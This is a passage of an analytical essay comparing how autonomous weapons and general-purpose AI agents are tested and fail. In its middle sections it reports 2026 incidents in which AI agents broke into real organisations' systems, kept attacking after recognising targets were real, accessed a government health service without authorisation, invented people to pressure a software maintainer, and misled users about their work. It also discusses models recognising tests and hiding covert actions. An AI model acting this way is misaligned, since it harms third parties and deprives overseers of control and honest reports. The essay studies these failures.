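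Engineers can overlook even a condition that everybody knows about. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific crossed the international date line and their computers failed. Scharre wrote in 2016 that every onboard system shut down and that the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) lists only the loss of navigation, the fuel subsystems and some communications. Both accounts rely on the same television remarks by a retired general, so the extent of the failure is uncertain, but the cause is not in dispute. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to crossing the date line.

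A program can leave its operating envelope under conditions that a person would not find difficult or even notice. A pilot crossing the date line, for example, sees only more ocean. A list of hard conditions, such as storms or heavy jamming, can therefore miss the envelope's edge. The documented envelope is based on the conditions that engineers thought of, and the real one can be smaller.

### Petrov and the value of context

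One night in 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, was responsible for alerting the Soviet leadership to an attack. As Horowitz and colleagues recount, he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. The usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

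In later interviews, Petrov said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The warning system had no way of using this fact about wars, which infrared sensors can't detect, but Petrov could use it because he understood what the alarm was for.

Petrov did not know that the alarm was false, however. He spoke of a funny feeling in his gut and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. At even odds, the decision depends on which mistake would be worse. Reporting a false alarm as real might have started a nuclear war, whereas if he had dismissed a real attack, ground radars would probably have detected it some minutes later. A program could make the same comparison if its designers had specified how bad each mistake would be, but designers of alarms tend to assume that an alarm should sound. The case is also famous because Petrov turned out to be right. It shows that understanding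 context can prevent a disaster, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often people in his position would be right.

Programmers could have turned Petrov's insight into a rule to treat any report of fewer than 50 missiles as suspect, and the F-22's engineers could have added a test for the date line. Such rules are easy to write after a failure, but a system might need endlessly many of them. Horowitz and colleagues observe that this is why rule-based systems often perform poorly in novel situations.

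A general-purpose model, by contrast, has learned from text about nuclear strategy, faulty sensors, time zones and friendly fire, and no engineer had to foresee which of these would matter. If someone describes a fast, low aircraft that does not answer an identification signal and asks for possible explanations, a current model will readily include a broken transponder. Scharre names more intelligent systems as one possible remedy for brittleness, because they can take more variables into account and work in more situations, but he adds that the extra complexity makes it harder for operators to predict what the system will do.

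If this argument is right, advanced AI is less likely than the weapons record suggests to fail badly as soon as events depart from a fixed set of rules. But it is easier for a model to suggest a broken transponder when asked than to notice, unprompted and in the middle of another task, that the situation is not what its instructions describe. In the summer of 2026, several models faced this harder test by accident.

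### Real companies inside a simulated exercise

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into the company Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

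All six runs were standard exercises in which the model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment. The models had received their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

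The incidents involved three models, and each responded differently to signs that its target was real. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name happened to match that of the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In each of these runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued anyway.

Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that the step it was considering would be a real and unacceptable attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was staged, because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for its secure connections and the computers around it gave the year as 2026. The organisations were genuine, but it never reconsidered. The harmful software it released ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company it had not been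 looking for.

The newest of the three, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 machines and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine it had entered had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being prompted.

Patriot could not have done what the research model did. No engineer had written a rule for the situation, and the model's instructions favoured the opposite. This is evidence that a general model can recognise that it is outside its intended conditions, although this one did so only after breaking in. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, a reading it has an interest in, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents are too few to establish it.

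Mythos 5 is the more instructive case because its error, like the F-22's failure at the International Date Line, involved a date. It had probably learned mostly from text written before 2026, so it treated the correct year as suspicious. The fighters' computers failed and the pilots noticed at once, whereas the model produced a plausible argument for ignoring the warning signs and kept working efficiently. Flexible reasoning makes a system less likely to break down in strange conditions, but it also lets the system explain away signs that the conditions are strange.

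A reasonable defence of the models is that people they had good reason to trust told them the targets were simulated, and such exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic classes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. This defence is fairly persuasive for Mythos 5, although Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised the exercise had become real. It is less persuasive for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says this model kept going because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

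### Competent action without authority

Patriot fails at its task when it shoots at a friendly jet, whereas the agents in these incidents did their tasks well but in places where they had no right to act. It therefore helps to distinguish the situations in which an agent works reliably from the actions it has permission to take. Patriot's designers had less need for this distinction because a missile battery can do little besides track objects and fire at them. An agent with a command line can do anything that its access and skill allow, and the person who gives it a task usually doesn't state the limits. For example, someone who asks for a summary of health spending wouldn't think to add that the agent must not break into a government server.

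An OpenAI agent did almost exactly that in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, it was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, and was supposed to use public statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics service run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told the Australian authorities it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

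This case is more troubling than Anthropic's in one respect, because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything or told it that its surroundings were fictional. It had an ordinary question to answer, and it treated a restriction on its access as one more obstacle.

OpenAI found the incident only in a later review of billions of runs. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the company later admitted its initial responses "fell short". TechRadar lists several other Australian public services that OpenAI's models had accessed during training and testing, including a state crime-mapping tool and a bushfire database.

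The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own case in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, staff had run seven models through a simulated hacking exercise 122 times. They had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

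Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That implies that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (about 3%) included such actions. Because the actions were clustered and the runs influenced one another, these percentages are not reliable estimates of the models' natural rates of misbehaviour. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

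AISI first points to the agents' persistence on a hard task, as they kept trying new ways to solve it. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within its scope, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. Nobody had told them not to target real people, because AISI had not previously thought models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI is still unsure when the agents recognised that their actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed.

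Sceptics can fairly say that these conditions were artificial, since the public does not get models with the filters off. Anthropic's figure is six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's is ten in 122, or about one in 12. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task and the access given, so neither figure is a forecast for everyday use. But the Medicare agent was doing an everyday task, and a rate of one in 23,500 is not reassuring for a system that runs millions of times. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

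The same problem affected GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had intended to release in October 2026. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), OpenAI expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian press account, adds that the developers had designed it not to give up easily when it met an obstacle. In internal tests, it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more prone to mislead users about what it had done. OpenAI held it back in late September, saying it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at reporting on its own work.

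These faults are hard to separate from what customers want. An agent that gives up at the first broken link is of little use, and training it to persist may also make it persist when the obstacle is a refusal. Greater capability doesn't reliably make this problem better or worse. Origo reports that, by OpenAI's account, GPT-6 Astra kept to more restrictions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that GPT-6.1 Astra then got worse on some safety measures. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model's slides and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. Even if they do, the model may not be any better at leaving a system alone when it lacks permission.

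Conventional autonomous weapons do nothing like this. A Harpy that finds no radar keeps searching until its flight ends, and does not look for another way to get a result. Anyone who estimates the risk from AI agents based on these weapons will therefore expect the agents to be clumsier and show less initiative than they do.

### How far a stray system can reach

Before a missile test, the testers work out where the missile could come down if its guidance failed, and keep people out of that area. If we ignore the air, a simple unpowered projectile launched at speed *v* over level ground cannot land further away than *v*²/*g*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 300 metres per second, the limit is about 9 km, and air resistance shortens it. A drone with an engine can go much further, but its fuel still limits its range. One with fuel for two and a half hours at 200 km/h cannot get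 more than 500 km from its launch point in still air.

A weapon can also hit only a limited number of targets. Scharre counts geographic reach and the amount of ammunition a weapon carries among the factors that determine its damage potential. These limits hold whatever the software does, so an engineer can tell which places a missile could not have reached, even without knowing why it turned.

A networked agent has no comparable radius. Once it has a connection, it can reach a server in Canberra as easily as one in the next room. Its limits are things like its running time, its computing budget, the passwords it holds and the connections its network permits, and somebody has to set these correctly. In Anthropic's tests, the company and its contractor both wrongly believed the models had no route to the internet. The earliest incident took place in April, and nobody found the mistake until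 the review in July. A similar mistake with a missile would be to badly underestimate the size of its fuel tank, but a range officer can check that by measuring the tank.

The comparison slightly understates the danger of missiles. A calculated radius describes where a missile could land, but not the consequences, which could be very serious if it struck a foreign warship. The radius also protects people only while the weapon is on a test range, because in a war commanders send weapons towards places they have not cleared.

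Developers can give an agent something like a radius by cutting it off from the network. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an internal model exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. NDTV reports that the company resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred for its frontier models. The barrier is still software, however, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems at about the same time. These models are good at finding flaws in software, whereas a missile cannot look for errors in the range officer's calculations.

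Isolation can also keep a system from doing its job, as the Air Force's rule did with Patriot. A battery cannot stop a ballistic missile if it must wait for permission, and an agent cannot look up what Victoria spends on skin medicines without an internet connection. Developers can keep a model offline during training, but many customers will want it online.

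## What testing can show

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, it also wounded 97 people, and no Patriot fired at it. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the local air base was switched on at the time. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traces the failure to a rounding error that grew with every hour the battery ran.

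### A clock that lost a third of a second

When Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and examines only that part of the sky, known as the range gate. If it finds an object there, it treats the object as a Scud and tracks it. The prediction depends on the Scud's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up, and the computer converted this count into seconds using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time fell slightly further behind the true time with every tick.

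The loss was about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. The clock ticks 3,600,000 times in 100 hours, which makes a total error of 0.34 seconds, and a Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how the error grew:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
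| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply that a Scud flies at about 2,000 metres per second, but the text of the same report gives its speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At that speed, the last shift would be about 575 metres. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because Patriot cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%. That takes about 20 hours, and this battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

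The Army had been warned two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing a shift of 20% after eight hours. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had used on their Patriots. American commanders had declined to use them for fear that they would shut the system down. Because the error grows in proportion to running time, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but Army officials did not do the calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. On 21 February they told crews that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. Switching the battery off and on again would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

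Ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault. Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and to move after a few hours in one place. After two hours the gate has shifted by about 14 metres, too little to matter, so a battery could have passed every two-hour test.

### Why known faults stay in weapons

The accident at Dhahran was foreseeable, since engineers understood the fault and had already written the fix. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames an earlier problem, the distance between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractor who wrote its software. The US military has usually bought software under the waterfall model, in which requirements, design, coding, testing and delivery follow in a fixed order. Operators comment mainly at the testing stage, when it is too late and too expensive to change the design. Ding cites a study of military aviation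 accidents that placed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage.

Tests may find faults that nobody fixes. Before the 2003 shootdowns, operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radar missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in crew training. Exercises had also shown that Patriot was poor at identifying friendly aircraft. A Pentagon advisory panel wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" about why this finding had never led to a robust fix.

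Software can also pass its tests despite a flaw because nobody wrote the relevant requirement. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company developing Aegis, argued for a display that would show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He was one of the few people on the project who had used similar systems in combat. His managers had reasonable objections, such as a lack of space on the screen, and his supervisor said the Navy had never asked for the feature. Crews therefore had to compare altitude readings and work out the change themselves. In 1988 the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* correctly recorded the Iranian airliner as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

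Ding studies four American cases, three of them accidents that followed waterfall development. In the fourth, a success, developers worked closely with the users of planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift. Ding did not look at weapons developed by the waterfall process that had no accidents, so the study shows how faults get through but not how much more often they do under that process.

Developers of general-purpose models work much more like the Kabul team. They release a model, see what users do with it and revise it within weeks or months, so Ding's history makes advanced AI look riskier in this respect than it is. But developers also release products with known faults. They have known since 2022 that instructions hidden in a web page can redirect a model that reads it, and they still sell agents that browse the web although nobody has a complete remedy.

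### How many trials it takes

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

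No army can fire 3,000 missiles to test one weapon, which would take more than eight years at one a day. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), a review of six major weapons, found that the Navy based its first operational assessment of the conventional Tomahawk cruise missile on four flights and added only four more before approving full production. Even if all eight had succeeded, the Navy could have ruled out only failure rates above about 31%. Combat adds little more data. Patriot, for example, had 12 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

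A developer can run a language model 3,000 times in an afternoon. Anthropic's search for break-ins covered 141,006 runs. If those runs had been independent and none had failed, the same formula would have put the failure rate below about 1 in 47,000. It is therefore too pessimistic to infer from missile testing that we can never collect enough trials of advanced AI.

Weapons engineers can also run cheap tests in simulators. The Navy tested Aegis radars at a land site in Moorestown, New Jersey, where the crew could simulate attacks but not fire missiles. The Pentagon's testing office told Congress that the results had an "excellent correlation" with tests at sea. GAO compared the land and sea results and found that this was not true of engagements, when Aegis has to hit its target.

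Many inexpensive test runs prove something only if the tests resemble real use, the tested version is the one people will use, and the system does not behave differently because it is being tested.

### When trials do not resemble use

Three thousand successful two-hour runs would have shown that Patriot's clock caused a failure in fewer than one in 1,000 runs of that length. But no number of two-hour runs would have been evidence about a 100-hour run, in which the clock error always reaches a third of a second.

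For the six weapons GAO reviewed, tests differed from real use in ways that tended to make the weapons look better. In *Weapons Testing*, her testimony to Congress on the review, Chelimsky (1988) reported that the operators were untypical in four of the six cases, mostly because they were "golden crews" with unusual skill or experience. All six tests put too little strain on the equipment. For example, testers flew Tomahawk only with maps they already knew to work, and checked the weather at the target by telephoning the test range. Some of the tanks used as targets for the heat-seeking Maverick missile were, by one estimate, 200 degrees Celsius hotter than one type of tank in service. The Pentagon also had no simulators for certain radar jammers. GAO had warned in an earlier review that Patriot and Aegis would enter service without being fully demonstrated in representative combat conditions.

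GAO did not claim that its six cases represented all weapons, and it accepted that some limits on testing were unavoidable. Safety was one reason for the limits. Aviation rules required two aircraft to follow each Tomahawk, keep it in sight and take control if necessary, so the Navy could not test it at night or in bad weather.

People who test AI agents face the same conflict. An agent that can reach real computers may damage them, as agents did in several tests in 2026, but an agent confined to a mock network meets few of the surprises it would meet in use. Once a model is on sale, developers can build tests from real users' requests, which gives them an advantage over weapons designers, who cannot collect data from a war before it happens.

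Users bring a general-purpose model tasks that nobody thought to test. Suppose that 1% of real use involves situations missing from the tests, and that the model fails in a tenth of them. It then fails at least once in every 1,000 uses on average, even if the developer has a million successful trials. The weapons record understates this problem because engineers can at least list the main conditions for a missile battery, such as running time, weather, jamming and the types of aircraft in the area. Nobody has such a list for a model that answers tax questions and also repairs a hospital's database.

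### When the tested version is not the one in use

In June 1986, the Navy tested a version of the Aegis radar that differed from the one it planned to install on its new destroyers. GAO found that the test version had one antenna array instead of four, a commercial power supply, and non-production computers and programs. Some components were missing or had substitutes. The Navy still used the results to support a decision on production, and did not expect to test the radar at sea with live missiles until 1990.

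The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict to adapt it to local conditions. The changes were sensible because engineers had designed the battery for slower targets, but evidence from before a change applies to the new version only if the change did not affect the behaviour in question. Ding also cites work by Rebecca Slayton, who found that missile defences need very different software settings in real use than in field tests.

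Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so the copy a customer gets can't have a defect that the tested one lacked, as a missile can if it has a faulty fuse or a badly soldered joint. But customers use the weights as part of a larger system, with their own instructions, tools, stored notes and permissions. Testing a model in a chat window doesn't show how it will behave with access to a company's payment system. Customers may also train the model further, and fine-tuning on insecure code or risky financial data has changed models' answers to unrelated questions.

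Strictly speaking, then, a developer should repeat the whole set of tests after each change to the weights or the surrounding system. This is usually impractical for a weapon, which is why the Navy used evidence from an older radar to support its claims about a newer one. It is practical for a model, at least where a program can score the answers. But developers still need time to repeat the tests before they release an update, and they may struggle to find it when a competitor is about to launch.

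### When the system recognises the test

During sea trials of Aegis cruisers, the crews could work out roughly when an attack would come, from which direction and with what kind of target. Aircraft dropped radar-reflecting chaff and then left the area shortly before some of the test attacks. The layout of the range allowed target drones to arrive from only one sector, and testers told GAO that the direction was easy to work out.

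The testers replied that the warnings were irrelevant because Aegis could fight in its fully automatic mode, without the crew. They were right about the software. Sailors watch more closely when they have been warned, but a program that compares tracks with written conditions applies the same conditions on a test range as in the Persian Gulf. Hand-written software treats a test differently only if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did to make diesel cars reduce their emissions during official tests.

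A language model can respond to signs of a test without anyone having programmed it to. It has learned from a great deal of text about AI, including descriptions of tests. Many tests resemble those descriptions, with an invented company, a convenient secret in an email and an obvious temptation. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves.

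In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, published an experiment in which they trained models to consider written rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across more than 180 test environments, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. For the smaller o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. But the trained models' reasoning also included more remarks that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they inserted them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

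Developers report similar findings in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that Apollo had found so much talk of testing in an early version that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the model considered, at least privately, that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test. The two figures do not show that awareness doubled, because the 29% includes signs in the model's internal activity, while the 13% counts only what the model wrote.

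Even a 29% recognition rate would do little harm if recognition happened at random. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves at a rate *q* in the rest. Testers will observe a rate of (1 − *a*)*q*. The true rate is 1.4 times the observed one when *a* is 0.29, which is easy to correct for, but 100 times the observed one when *a* is 0.99.

However, models are unlikely to recognise tests at random. A request to tidy a spreadsheet looks the same in a test as in an office. An unguarded chance to copy a company's secrets or disable its monitoring is rare in ordinary work but common in safety tests, so the more serious the misbehaviour testers look for, the more likely a capable model is to recognise the test. The average recognition rate over all transcripts can therefore be low even when *a* is close to 1 for the tests that matter most.

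A model that recognises a test may look safer than it is, but it may also behave as it normally would, or behave worse because it concludes that nothing it does is real. Mythos 5 behaved worse for this reason when it released harmful software on what it took to be a staged internet. Testers are also working on tests that are harder to recognise. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its models were much less able to tell normal use apart from tests built from anonymised past conversations. Such tests help assess how models handle ordinary requests, but few past conversations gave a model an opportunity to cause a disaster.

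The weapons record is especially misleading about testing general-purpose AI, because engineers spent forty years testing Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx without gaining any practice with software that can detect when it is being tested.

### Success half the time

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR first records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

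In late 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that it would succeed at about half of tasks of that length, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. By May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of a newer model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and said that its tests could not reliably measure anything longer. Commentators usually quote the 50% figure, but if a model fails at half of all five-hour tasks, someone needs to check its work on every one.

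The two figures for Opus 4.5 are enough to work out what the curve implies at higher levels of reliability. It has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. With *h* at 289 minutes and a success rate of 80% at 27 minutes, *b* is about 0.58. The success rate then reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about seven seconds. This is an extrapolation far outside the range in which METR had useful data, and a few faulty tasks could distort it, so nobody should read it as a measurement. It does show how quickly a horizon can shrink when the required reliability rises.

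Rules for weapons sometimes require reliability well above 99%. The 1996 protocol on mines, part of the UN convention under which the current talks on autonomous weapons are held, requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to have a self-destruct mechanism and a backup. Together, these must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works after 120 days. Mines are cheap enough for manufacturers to test thousands of them, so they can run the 3,000 trials needed to check this standard.

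The mine standard concerns safety and METR's horizons concern ability, so comparing them needs some care. An agent that fails one of METR's tasks has typically written a program that does not work, and the person who asked for it can try again. Armed forces also accept weapons that often miss, as long as the misses do not endanger the wrong people. A low 99% horizon is therefore no evidence that an agent is dangerous, but it is a good reason not to give the agent a job where a single failure is serious and nobody checks the result.

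### Correction after release

Defenders of current practice can reply that models do not need to meet a weapon's standard before release, because developers can test them far more widely than any missile and monitor them in use. Nobody can undo a missile strike on an airliner, but developers can quickly replace a faulty model for all its users at once.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Its automated tests and trials with a small share of users had looked favourable, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. During the Kabul airlift, military planning software struggled with the number of flights, and its developers put in several fixes within 12 hours, according to Ding. Ding cautions that this was a single mission and that a failure would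 have had different consequences from those in the other three cases.

Dhahran supports part of the reply. Israeli monitoring found the fault, and the Army had new software ready five days after it received the data. The software then took ten days to reach the battery because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. A company that runs its model on its own servers has no such delay. But faster delivery would not have fixed the other mistake. A message telling crews to restart every few hours would probably have been enough. The Army did send a message on 21 February, but it lacked that advice because nobody had worked out what the fault meant for a crew in the field.

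The reply works well for faults that are common, visible and reversible, such as flattery, but is much weaker for rare or hidden ones. Anthropic's models first broke into a real company's systems in April 2026, and nobody noticed until July. A developer also cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, because anyone may keep a copy. Monitoring finds a fault that occurs once in a million uses only after about a million uses, so the public ends up doing the testing that the developer did not do.

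### The Pentagon's testing office

Whoever builds a system has an interest in good test results. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it feared that the armed services were not testing their weapons realistically or reporting the results fully. The office approves test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapons work.

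The office's independence did not guarantee accurate reports. In 1988, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate statements in every report to Congress that it reviewed from the office, and the errors consistently made the weapons look better. The office was new and had been short of staff, and even after growing it had little more than 40 people.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Unnamed sources in Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*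 (2025) attributed the cuts to senior leaders' frustration with the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system.

Press accounts differ on how many people the office had before, but the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. Staff told GAO that they each had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO had found a risk but not a confirmed case. It also quotes Hegseth's case for speed: "We mean to increase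 acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That is a serious argument when soldiers are waiting for a weapon they need, but at Dhahran a fault in the Patriot system passed from acquisition into operations.

The office has since removed its public reports from its website. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, but the removal makes it harder for outsiders to check the Pentagon's claims. The United States has never had an equivalent office for general-purpose models. Their developers do most of the testing and invite groups such as Apollo to do some of it. But anyone with an account can run their own trials on a commercial model, while members of the public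 cannot test a weapon such as a Patriot battery.

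## Predicting behaviour and explaining it afterwards

Tests can establish how often a system does its job, but its user may still not know what it will do next. An anti-personnel mine is simple and fairly dependable, yet whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. According to Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*, the ICRC is referring to both anti-personnel mines and new AI systems.

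### Two meanings of "predictable"

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it does its task as accurately and reliably as it did in testing or earlier use. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. Operational predictability becomes harder to achieve as the task and surroundings grow more complex and as more systems interact.

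Loitering munitions such as Harpy are expendable aircraft that circle over an area, detect a target and crash into it. Bode and Watts (2023) point out in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that operators can anticipate the broad category of target, such as tanks or air defences, but may not know exactly when or where the attack will happen. Most current models are marketed as needing a person's approval for each strike, which removes much of this uncertainty if the approval is more than a formality.

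Suppose Harpy works as designed on 99% of flights, and eight radars in its search area match its profile. If the crew don't know which one it will find first, their best guess about what it will hit has about a 12% chance of being right (0.99 × 1/8). For an equally reliable missile fired at one known radar, the figure is 99%. Making Harpy perfectly reliable would raise the crew's chance only to 12.5%, whereas moving it to an area with only one matching radar would raise it to 99%. Bode and Watts quote a similar conclusion from Article 36, that predictability depends less on the technology alone than on how it interacts with a specific environment.

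However, the crew may not need to guess correctly. If all eight radars are hostile and stand in empty desert, any of them is an acceptable target. The crew must know whether the weapon could hit anything they would want to spare. This is easier than knowing the target and time in advance, and it is sometimes possible with a conventional autonomous weapon.

### Knowing where a system will fail

Scharre argues that a complex autonomous system may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, and calls it a common misunderstanding that such systems are unpredictable. But nobody can verify the system's behaviour under all conditions, so its operators are unsure when it will fail and cannot avoid those situations. For example, if a recogniser makes one mistake in 100 and all its mistakes happen in fog, its users can switch it off in fog. If nobody has identified the circumstances in which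 it makes those mistakes, its users can do little except accept the risk or check every result.

Written rules do not remove this uncertainty. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at those lower rates, the F-35 fighter, with more than 20 million lines, would still have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reached zero in the space shuttle's software, but only after teams of engineers worked painstakingly through about 500,000 lines.

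But engineers who can read a rule can work out what it will do in a case they have never tried. Once they understood Patriot's clock, they could calculate the error after 100 hours without running a battery that long. They cannot make a comparable calculation for a learned system. The Pentagon's test manual, *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), warns that black-box software and AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

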